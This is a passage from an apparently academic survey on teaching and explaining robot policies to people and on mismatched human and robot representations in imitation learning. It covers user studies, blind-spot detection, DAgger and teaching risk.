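A designer who does not know how viewers will reason may want a summary that suits both kinds of viewer. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) looked for such summaries in the same domains in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*. They found some for Pac-Man and HIV. For example, an HIV summary made for a viewer who generalises broadly from each example was also more useful to a reward-inferring viewer than one made for a viewer who generalises narrowly. They found none for the grid, so a designer would have to know how the viewer reasons in that domain.

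### The study with 147 people

To see how people reason, Lage and colleagues recruited 147 participants on Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw one summary for either the HIV simulator or the grid, and the summary was designed for imitation or reward inference. The HIV summaries contained 12 states and the grid summaries 24. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that medical knowledge would not help. They left out Pac-Man because many people already have expectations about it.

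Participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions. They then predicted the agent's action in three practice states and nine test states, with the summary still in view. Afterwards they described how they had made their predictions. One researcher classified the descriptions and another checked the classification.

The table gives the share of correct predictions in the nine test states for the simulated viewers and the participants. Guessing would have scored 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the grid.

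| Task | Summary designed for | Simulated imitating viewer | Simulated reward-inferring viewer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV | Reward inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid | Reward inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the HIV task, 78 per cent of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for the patient in the summary whose results were most similar. Only one participant described anything like inferring a goal. People who saw the summary designed for imitation were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those who saw the mismatched one. The difference is statistically significant and amounts to about one more correct answer out of nine.

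There are two reasons to treat this difference with caution. First, Lage and colleagues chose the summaries and test states so that matching would make a large difference to the simulated viewers. Over all the states outside the summary, the simulated imitating viewer scored 0.89 with the matching HIV summary and 0.76 with the other, a much smaller gap than in the nine test states. People might also gain less from a matching summary in ordinary use. Second, one summary consisted of 12 separate states and the other of trajectories three states long. Consecutive states of a patient are often alike, so people who saw the trajectories may simply have seen less variety.

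In the grid, the type of summary made no difference. People were right 38 per cent of the time with one and 37 per cent with the other. When they explained their reasoning, about 27 per cent described something like reward inference, 15 per cent described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The 20 people who described reward inference were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the 11 who described imitation. This fits the simulations, in which reward inference worked better on the grid, though these 20 may also have been the more careful participants. They did no better with the summary designed for reward inference than with the other one.

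The features people used may explain why. In the grid, some people relied on position, although the agent used only colour. In the HIV task, some participants compared the heights of individual bars in the charts of patients' measurements, while others tried to match the overall shape of the chart. The similarity graph gives every viewer the same features, so it can't represent these differences. Reasoning from position could have lowered people's scores with a matching summary and sometimes helped them with a mismatched one. With mismatched summaries in the grid, people did better than the simulated viewers, who scored only 0.11 and 0.22.

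### Testing the viewer along the way

The methods so far fix the whole summary in advance, so they cannot adapt if the viewer misunderstands the first example. In an earlier study, Lee and colleagues taught people with a fixed series of demonstrations, which helped them with the later ideas but made them worse at the early ones, possibly because the series moved on too quickly.

Lee and colleagues developed *closed-loop teaching*, which tests viewers during teaching and uses their answers to choose what comes next. The program keeps a large collection of guesses about the reward weights the viewer has in mind. After each demonstration, it lowers its rating of the guesses that conflict with the demonstration, with larger reductions for greater conflicts, and leaves the other ratings unchanged. A wrong answer in a test shifts the collection towards weights that would explain the answer. An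 exact model could not account for such an answer. If the viewer has seen that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps, but answers as if it equals the penalty for one, no weights fit both the demonstration and the answer.

The program chooses demonstrations by predicting what the viewer would wrongly expect. After seeing the robot take two extra steps to avoid mud, a viewer might think that crossing mud is as bad as taking five extra steps, and so expect the robot to take four extra steps to avoid it elsewhere. But crossing mud is only as bad as three extra steps, so the robot goes straight through. This route would surprise the viewer, which makes it a good next demonstration. The program adds one such piece of information at a time, then asks the viewer to predict the robot's route on a new map. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows the correct route,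 gives a simpler demonstration of the same point and tests the viewer again. If the viewer fails again, it keeps testing and correcting until the viewer gets one right.

Lee and colleagues tried this on 206 people recruited online and analysed the results of 204. Each participant learned about the delivery robot and a harder task, in which an agent can fetch a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. One group saw only demonstrations, another also took tests and saw the correct answers, and a third received the full programme. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same for all groups. Everyone then predicted the agent's route in six new situations per task. The researchers scored each prediction by its *regret*, which is how much less reward the predicted route would earn than the best one.

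Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full programme. The full programme reduced regret by 43 per cent compared with demonstrations alone, mostly because of the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The group given tests and corrections did not differ significantly from either of the others. The study therefore shows that the full programme helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from modelling the viewer's beliefs, since practice and correction might account for much of it.

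Participants did not notice the benefit. The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the agent. In the skateboard task, people who took tests without further demonstrations found the teaching less usable than people who took no tests. Some said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

### Starting from what the viewer already believes

Viewers often already have expectations about a robot, for instance from using an earlier version of it, so one person may learn nothing new from an example that corrects another's mistake. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, therefore question the viewer to find out what to explain. Their program starts with a list of policies that the viewer might attribute to the robot. For a rescue robot with four jobs, the list contains the 24 possible orders of the jobs. The viewer predicts what the robot will do in a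 few states, which the program chooses so that the answers will best distinguish between the listed policies. The program uses the answers to estimate how strongly the viewer believes in each policy, then shows the examples that should most increase belief in the true one.

The model also allows for examples that the viewer fails to understand. Suppose the viewer gives the true policy a probability of 0.2, and the next example rules out policies that together have a probability of 0.5. A viewer who understands the example should raise the true policy's probability to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the chance of understanding is one half, the program calculates an expected probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The program revises the chance of understanding according to how many questions the viewer has answered correctly.

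The program estimated simulated viewers' beliefs acceptably after about three quizzes of four questions each, but it did less well with people. Qian and colleagues described a robot's aims to 33 people online, quizzed them, and checked whether the program could recover the described policy. It did so for 12 people in the rescue task and only 2 in a task where a robot had to find the right door, and it picked a very similar policy for another 7 and 12 people respectively. But participants answered only about 9 and 6 of the 12 questions in line with the description, so when the program picked a different policy, it may sometimes have been right about what they believed.

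A second experiment tested 30 students in person. They learned how a robot behaved, heard that a software update might have changed its behaviour, and then saw either personalised or standard examples of the new behaviour. On questions about the robot's aims and priorities, students who saw personalised examples scored 86 per cent in the door task and 88 per cent in the rescue task, compared with 71 and 77 per cent for the others. The personalised group also predicted individual actions better. Each group had only 15 students, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

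A list of candidate policies works only if it includes the true one, and the calculations grow with its length. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein avoid the list in a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They represent the viewer's beliefs as a probability distribution over all possible rewards, and draw samples from it to find out what the viewer expects. The value of showing action a in state s is

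P(a | s, true reward) / average of P(a | s, sampled reward).

If the agent takes an action with probability 0.9 and the viewer expects it with probability 0.1, showing it is worth 9. If the viewer expects it with probability 0.9, showing it is worth 1. The program plans trajectories that collect as much of this value as possible, so a trajectory can pass through unremarkable states to reach a surprising one.

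Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with three goals of different value and a simulated viewer. The viewer estimated the three rewards more accurately after seeing the selected demonstrations than after seeing ordinary demonstrations of the agent. They have not yet compared the method with other machine-teaching methods or tested it on people.

### The features behind the model

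All these models let the viewer's beliefs vary but fix the features, or at least the states, that the viewer thinks in. Huang and colleagues assume that people know which features matter to the car, and leave establishing this common ground to later research. Lee and colleagues told participants the features before teaching began. In Qian and colleagues' model, every policy a viewer might have in mind distinguishes the same states as the robot's policy. Choudhury and colleagues assume that the viewer knows the states, the actions and their effects, and lacks only knowledge of the reward.

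Suppose the delivery robot's detour around the mud runs along a wall, and a viewer concludes that the robot prefers to stay near walls. No value of m expresses this belief. Each time the viewer predicts a detour, a program that infers m from the viewer's predictions will treat the prediction as evidence that the viewer has learned about mud. If the viewer makes a mistake on a map without walls, the program will infer that the viewer underestimates how strongly the robot avoids mud, and will show more mud. Testing reveals the error, but the program can interpret it only in terms of the features it already has. Lage and colleagues recommend involving people in selecting summaries, partly because viewers of the same task differed in the features they used.

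## Why do a person and a learning agent represent the same state differently?

### From one state to two policies

Suppose a person is teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They share a state s, because they are in the same room at the same moment, but neither has access to all of it. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, describe in two steps what each of them has instead. An *observation* is whatever the person's senses or the robot's sensors pick up from the state, o_H for the human and o_R for the robot. Each party then turns its observations so far into a representation, φ_H(o_H) or φ_R(o_R), which keeps some of the information and combines it into a useful form. The person might turn several glances at the cup into a rough idea of its shape, for instance. Each party's policy depends only on its own representation:

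π_H(a | φ_H(o_H)) for the person, and π_R(a | φ_R(o_R)) for the robot.

A robot that copies a person has to link the person's actions to its own representation, φ_R, although the person chose them using theirs, φ_H. This works only if the robot can recover from φ_R whatever the actions depended on. Bobu and colleagues argue that we should not expect the two representations to match in this way on their own.

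A person and a learning agent can represent the same state differently because their different sensors give them different observations. Even with the same observations, their representations can differ because of a designer's choices, the limits of human attention, or accidents of training.

### Different sensors

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) points out that a laser scanner measures the three-dimensional shape of objects and a camera records their colour, but neither does both. A car with only a laser scanner could locate a traffic light but not tell whether it was red or green, however long it trained. Sometimes the robot has more information than the person, for example when its camera shows a useful tool that the person cannot see.

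Memory can make up for some missing information, as it could for the agent on the grid of coloured tiles. That is why Bobu and colleagues define a representation over the whole history of observations.

### Features chosen in advance

Designers often give a robot a fixed list of features, such as the distance from its hand to the table. Bobu and Peng (2022) note in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that a designer can anticipate only some of what the robot's users will want. One user may want coffee as fast as possible, even if some spills, while another may care most about not spilling it. If the list has no feature for spills, the second user cannot teach the robot to avoid them.

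A simulator can impose the same limit. In an example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a car learns to drive in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it represents a street with an ambulance the same way as a street without one, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the car would never encounter an ambulance there.

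### What people leave out

People plan with only part of what they see. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that they weigh the usefulness of each detail against the effort of thinking about it. The value of considering a set of details c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) is how well the resulting plan works in the real task and |c| is the number of details. Suppose that thinking about one obstacle costs as much as walking one step. If overlooking an obstacle would lead to a five-step detour, considering it is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Considering an obstacle in a far corner, away from any sensible route, is worth −1, so a planner does better to ignore it.

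To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings were generally higher for obstacles that the model predicted people would consider. People might notice whatever lies near their path, so the researchers also designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 participants saw two obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The model helped to predict their answers more than any of ten alternative explanations, including some based on visual cues. Memory is only indirect evidence of what people considered while planning, but several measures of it gave the same result.

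A simplified view can also leave out something useful. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She takes the building for an obstacle and goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way through will conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues built mazes with similar passages and showed 100 people the routes of simulated walkers, some of whom overlooked the passages. Participants were good at inferring both what a walker had noticed and which goal it preferred. A program that inferred only the reward got the preference wrong when the walker had overlooked the passages.

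Attention can fail even when people know what matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to that distance or was too busy to control it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

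exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ is the total of feature i over the demonstration, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention the person pays to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ explains the demonstration equally well.

People also add features that the agent lacks. In Lage and colleagues' grid study, for example, participants explained a policy based on colour in terms of position.

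### What training leaves in

In many robots, a neural network learns its own encoding from camera images and instructions instead of using a list of features, and it can pick up coincidences in the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many separate projects. They told three such policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently picked up a coke can instead. The collection contains both tasks, but in different parts.

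In another test, a robot policy was trained to follow one instruction using footage from viewpoint A and a different instruction using footage from viewpoint B. When it was given the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. The policy had learned to associate the viewpoint with the action and ignored the instruction, which a person would have followed.

Xing and colleagues explain this by the way projects collect data. They measure how closely tasks and viewpoints are linked on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large sets of recordings with no tasks or viewpoints in common, the link is

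4 / (C + 4),

where C is the variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets, measured as entropy in bits and added up. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the task. If each has two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints, C is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. The viewpoint then reveals which set a recording comes from but not which of its two tasks it shows. Filming the same tasks from the viewpoints of both sets weakens the link further. Where new recordings are too expensive, altering existing images to add variety also reduced the problem, both in simulation and on a real robot.

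### Measuring the mismatch

Bobu and colleagues want a robot's representation to contain everything in the person's and little else. It should also be easy to translate into the person's terms, so that the robot can learn the translation from a few examples and use it to explain itself. They combine these aims in a measure of alignment:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R).

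The matrix F predicts each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's features. The measure uses the F with the smallest total squared error over all states. The score is the negative of that error, minus a penalty λ for each of the robot's features. Higher scores are better, and no score can exceed zero.

Suppose the robot with the coffee records only its distance from the laptop, while the person also notices whether the cup is upright (1) or not (0). There are four states:

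| State | Distance | Cup upright | Prediction from distance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The robot's distance predicts the person's distance perfectly. For the cup, the prediction is a weight w times the distance, and the total squared error is

(w − 1)² + w² + (3w − 1)² + (3w)² = 20w² − 8w + 2.

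The error is smallest at w = 0.2, where it is 1.2, so the score is −1.2 − λ. If the robot gets a feature for the cup, the error disappears and the score becomes −2λ, which is better if λ is below 1.2.

The measure also has some weaknesses. In the example, distance contains no information about the cup, since the cup is upright in half of the states at either distance. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 2, yet predicting from distance reduces it to 1.2, because F has no constant term. With a constant term, the best prediction would be 0.5 in every state and the error would be 1. The error also depends on the units, so it would be a hundred times as large if the person's cup feature were 10 or 0 instead of 1 or 0. Finally, the measure doesn't reflect how much harm a missing feature would cause.

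A larger obstacle is that nobody can observe φ_H directly. Bobu and colleagues present the formula as a standard for comparing methods, and offer no practical method for finding the representation with the best score.

### Blind spots

A missing feature matters most when it leads to a wrong action. The robot represents states 1 and 2 in the table as a single state, so it has to act the same way in both. Continuing to move is fine while the cup is upright but wrong once it has tipped over. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a state in the agent's representation a *blind spot* if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states it represents. If stopping were acceptable in both states, a robot that stopped would have no blind spot there, although its representation would be just as incomplete.

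Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed a method that uses a teacher's feedback to predict where an agent's blind spots are. The teacher can see features that the agent lacks, and can either demonstrate the task or watch the agent and correct it. Both kinds of feedback are ambiguous. Even if the teacher accepts the agent's action in a state many times, the state may still be a blind spot, because a feature the agent can't see, such as an ambulance, may not have appeared yet. If a demonstration differs from what the agent would have done, the agent's action may still have been acceptable.

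The method first estimates how reliable the feedback is and combines the labels for each state into one judgement. It then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states without feedback, repeating the known blind spots during training because they are rare. It also sets a threshold for treating a state as a blind spot, and the agent asks for help in states above that threshold. The agent still cannot recognise an ambulance, but it may learn to ask for help near large vehicles of a certain colour. This works only if blind spots are related to features the agent has.

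The researchers tested the method on two simple games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. It trains only with good fruit, but in the test some fruit on the right-hand side is harmful, and the agent has no feature for fruit type. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes. It learns to fly high, which is dangerous near copper pipes, and it cannot tell copper from steel. No people took part; the teacher was a program trained on the full version of each game.

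The table shows results for a lenient teacher, who objected only to relatively serious mistakes. F1 is an accuracy measure that penalizes both missed blind spots and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | Catcher: F1 in new states | FlappyBird: reward | FlappyBird: how often the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of differences | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
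| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| None, agent never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, agent always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best because they covered the situations that the agent reached. An expert stays away from harmful fruit, so its demonstrations rarely show what to do near it. Reviewing the differences between the demonstrations and the agent's choices made the results worse. Without a review, the agent treated every difference as a possible blind spot and often asked for help. The review marked many early states as safe, so the agent kept flying without asking and reached dangerous states that no demonstration had covered.

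When the teacher accepted only the best action, the three kinds of feedback gave similar results. In Catcher, feedback on randomly chosen states produced much better predictions, with F1 scores of at least 0.70 in new states, but people do not normally teach that way. Even the best agent in the table did far worse than one that always asked for help. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that a lower threshold would prevent more mistakes, but the agent would ask for help more often.

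Some other methods look for signs of a mismatch in the robot's own calculations. Bobu and Peng describe robots that lose confidence when no combination of their features explains what the person does, and others that compare several neural networks and treat disagreement as a warning. But a clumsy demonstration can look just like one that depends on a feature the robot lacks. A robot with many features can also miss a mismatch, because it may find a wrong explanation that fits the person's behaviour.

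### Is a closer match always better?

Teaching is easier when the teacher's and student's representations match more closely. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) reports simulations in which a teacher showed a student one example of each category, and the student classified everything else by its most similar example. Among teachers with the same error rate, those who judged similarity more like the student did got better results, unless the error rate was too high. A closer match also helps with explanation, because a robot that can translate its representation into a person's terms can show what it has understood.

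The cost is human effort. Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found that every kind of representation requires some:

| Robot's representation | Does it contain what matters to the person? | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors pick it up | Provide a very large and varied set of examples |
| List of features | Only if somebody thought of it | Write or teach the features |
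| Learned encoding | Only if training preserved it | Design training tasks or label examples |
| Graph of objects and relations | Only if somebody included it | Build and maintain the graph |

Teaching a robot features helps only if people do it well. In one study that Bobu and colleagues cite, using features that people had taught one at a time produced only a third of the error that using raw observations did, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

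Recent research tries to make this effort more productive. In *CIVIL* (2025), people use markers and spoken explanations to point out the relevant objects while they demonstrate a task. The robot learns to ignore everything else, and afterwards it no longer needs the markers or explanations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken corrections to establish which features matter and demonstrations to show how much they matter. Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations with those features in mind. This produced more accurate estimates of the reward than asking random questions, but the robot can ask only about features it already represents.

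Aligning an agent's representation with a worse one can make the agent worse at its task. In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026), researchers trained the representations of four robot policies to resemble that of DINOv2, a model that encodes images. Two of the policies then succeeded more often at their tasks and two less often. The two that got worse had scored higher than DINOv2 before the training on a measure of how well an encoding groups situations that call for similar movements. The experiment does not show what would happen if a policy were aligned with a person's representation, but a person's view of a task can also be worse than the robot's in some respects.

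A robot can lose useful information by matching a person's representation too closely. Suppose the robot with the coffee gets a third feature, for a tool the person cannot see. If that feature does not help predict anything the person notices, it lowers the alignment score by λ, however useful the tool is. Bobu and colleagues recognise that a robot's representation may be more complete than the person's, and suggest that the robot should then teach the person what is missing. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves a related result about models that advise people. If people make mistakes, and the model that agrees with them best differs from the one that best makes up for their weaknesses, no single model can be the best at both.

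A robot can also keep two representations. Zhang, Bansal and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance* that robots need exact positions to control their movements, while people judge robots by simple relations, such as whether the gripper is holding the ball. Their robot uses positions to act and a list of yes-or-no relations to decide when to ask for feedback. Four relations, for example, divide infinitely many positions into 16 groups. The robot asks for feedback mainly in groups where it has predicted people's judgements badly or has received few judgements.

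In three simulated tasks, with a program as the teacher, this robot performed about as well as one that received feedback at every step, but needed only 6.2, 1.6 and 8.4 per cent as much feedback. Zhang and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real robot, with six people each. In the harder task, dropping a ball into a hoop, their method clearly outperformed the alternatives with feedback on 17 per cent of the steps. An expert had to write the list of relations for each task beforehand, so the robot could still miss a relation that mattered to its teachers.

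## What goes wrong when a learner copies a teacher who represents the state differently?

The agent on the grid of coloured tiles cannot tell the two left-hand corners apart. Suppose again that a person wants it to walk to the top left corner and wait there. In the demonstrations, 70 per cent of the time spent in these two corners is in the top left, where the person waits, and 30 per cent is in the bottom left, where the person steps up. If the agent has to pick one action for both corners, waiting matches the person most often, but the agent still differs from the person 30 per cent of the time in these corners, however many demonstrations it sees.

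Standard training, which rewards the learner for giving a high probability to whatever the teacher did, does worse still. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that the learner averages the teacher's behaviour over all the states it cannot tell apart. The agent waits with probability 0.7 and steps up with probability 0.3 in both corners, so it differs from the teacher in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of cases. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, a learner that minimises squared error learns the average angle. When the teacher sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, that average can steer the learner into the obstacle.

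### When the teacher's extra knowledge does no harm

A teacher can see more than the learner without causing any error. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a sufficient condition for exact copying:

a_T ⊥ o_T | o_L.

Here o_T and o_L are what the teacher and the learner observe in the same state, and a_T is the teacher's action. The condition means that once we know what the learner observes, also knowing what the teacher observes doesn't help us predict the teacher's action. It holds on the grid if the person demonstrates the way to the blue tile by stepping right from each left-hand corner. The person can tell which corner it is, but takes the same action in both.

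When the condition fails, the harm depends on how bad the result of the wrong action is. Weihs and colleagues describe a task in which copying is worse than having no teacher. The learner faces four doors. One hides a reward of 1 and opens only with a fixed code, which the learner could find by trial and error. The other three open without a code. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the other two each hide a penalty of 2, and which door hides the reward changes from run to run.

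The teacher knows which door has the reward of 2 and opens it. Over many runs, the learner sees the teacher open each of the three doors equally often, so it picks one at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −0.67 on average. The learner would earn 1 by entering the code, but the teacher never enters it because opening the right door earns 2.

A teacher that already knows the answer does not demonstrate how to look for it. In another example by Weihs and colleagues, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the learner sees only one tile to either side. The learner should walk to one end and turn round if the goal is not there. But the teacher sees the goal and goes left in half of the runs and right in the other half, so a learner that copies it takes each step in a random direction until an end comes into view. If the ends are ten tiles away, the learner takes 81 steps on average to see one,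 instead of the nine it would take by walking straight. In a two-dimensional version of the task, learners did better with teachers whose view was closer to their own.

### How errors grow over a long task

The 30 per cent figure applies to the states the teacher visits. Once the agent acts for itself, its mistakes affect which states come next. An agent that waits in both left-hand corners and starts in the bottom left one will stay there and be wrong at every step.

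If a learner errs with probability ε in the states its teacher visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps, according to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square by imagining a learner that never gets back on track after its first mistake. A mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is

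Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + (T − 2)ε(1 − ε)² + … + ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹.

With ε = 0.01, the loss is about 0.5 steps in a 10-step task and 37 steps in a 100-step task, or about seventy times the loss for ten times as many steps.

The loss grows more slowly if the learner can recover. Ross and colleagues show that it is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over straight afterwards, T is the number of steps, and ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. With u = 3 and ε = 0.01, the loss over 100 steps is at most 3. They developed a method called DAgger to lower this error rate. The learner acts, the teacher gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the answers so far. But DAgger does not help with the two corners, where the teacher's answers still conflict.

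Mammadov and colleagues tested copying on simulated tasks with this kind of mismatch. In one, the agent starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and has to reach a particular corner, but only the teacher knows which one. In another, the agent crosses a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring tiles, while the learner sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see the rest. The teachers always succeeded, and the table shows how often each learner did.

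| How the learner was trained | Finding the corner | Crossing the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations | 24% | 12% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% |
| Rewards only, no teacher | 100% | 100% |

A learner that went to a random corner and stayed there would succeed 25 per cent of the time, so learners got almost no information from the recorded demonstrations about where to go. The bottom row shows that neither task requires the teacher's extra information. When Mammadov and colleagues repeated the training with learners that saw everything the teachers saw, all the copying methods matched or came close to the teachers. In a third task, DAgger raised success from 28 to 84 per cent. Much of the loss in that task probably came from unfamiliar states, a problem that practice can fix. Mammadov and colleagues' own method avoids the mismatch by training the teacher to rely only on what the learner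 can also see.

### Is the length of the task to blame?

Other research suggests that task length does less damage when there is no mismatch. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the loss need not grow with task length if the training objective is suitable, the total reward stays within a fixed range, and the learner can represent the teacher's policy. It did not grow in their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

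*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) used similar walking tasks, but its teachers knew the exact state and its learners had only the last few observations. As tasks lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, the loss from copying recorded demonstrations grew strongly, and the loss with DAgger grew less. Song and colleagues suggest that this growth comes mainly from the learner's inability to represent the teacher's policy, rather than from a shortage of demonstrations. This explanation is not conclusive because it rests on a comparison between two separate studies.

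*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the error from this inability irreducible, since neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that learners can in principle keep the error from growing over a long task, but that algorithms fast enough to be practical can achieve only part of this improvement.

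*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) shows that if a learner remembers its past observations, and these contain all the information the teacher relies on, the limit on its loss is the same as if the teacher had no extra information. How much the past helps depends on how predictable the world is. Song and colleagues analyse a sensor that gives a wrong reading with probability δ. In a predictable world, each reading adds to what the learner knows, and the total loss stays roughly proportional to δ however long the task lasts. If the next state is completely random, old readings don't help, and the learner's behaviour can drift from the teacher's in proportion to δ times the number of steps. In their experiments with a simulated dog and humanoid, learning from rewards improved relative to copying the teacher as they added noise to the movements.

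Song and colleagues also point out that a learner is most likely to confuse similar states. This confusion does little harm if the teacher acts similarly in all of them. In two noisy tasks, the best teacher to copy was one trained with more noise than the task contained, possibly because its actions changed less abruptly from one state to the next.

### Inferring the reward from a single cell

A learner that infers the teacher's reward, instead of copying actions, can also go wrong. Haug and colleagues show how with a row of five cells:

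| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent must move one cell left or right at each step, and each run is equally likely to start in any cell. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between cells 4 and 5, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run.

The learner can navigate the row, but its only feature for judging what the teacher wants is whether the agent is in the middle cell. It looks for a policy that matches the teacher's visits to that cell. Going right does this, but so does the mirror-image policy, which goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2. The mirror-image policy earns −0.75 per step, and the demonstrations don't help the learner choose between the two.

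The teacher can reduce the danger by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4:

| Demonstration | Reward per step if the learner copies it | Reward per step if the learner picks the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The cautious demonstration has a better worst case, so Haug and colleagues recommend it to a teacher who cannot control which policy the learner will choose. But if the learner is equally likely to choose either policy, its expected reward is zero with both demonstrations.

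### Teaching risk

To measure the danger, Haug and colleagues write the reward of a state as ⟨w*, φ(s)⟩, where φ(s) lists the teacher's features and w* their weights. They scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A converts the teacher's features into the learner's. The *teaching risk* is

ρ(A; w*) = max ⟨w*, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

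If Av = 0, the learner cannot see a change of v in the features. The teaching risk is the largest effect that such a change, of length at most 1, can have on the reward. It is 0 if no hidden change affects the reward, and 1 if everything that affects the reward is hidden.

When the learner sees some of the teacher's features and none of the others, the risk is the square root of the sum of the squared hidden weights. In the five-cell example, every cell is a feature. The squared rewards are 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, which add up to 2.5, so the squared weights after scaling are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The risk falls as more cells become visible:

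| Cells the learner sees | Sum of squared hidden weights | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.45 |

### A limit on the loss

Let μ(π) be the total of each feature that a policy π can expect to accumulate, with later steps counting for less. Haug and colleagues' Theorem 1 compares the teacher's policy π_T with the learner's policy π_L. If

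‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε,

then

|⟨w*, μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)⟩| < ε / σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π).

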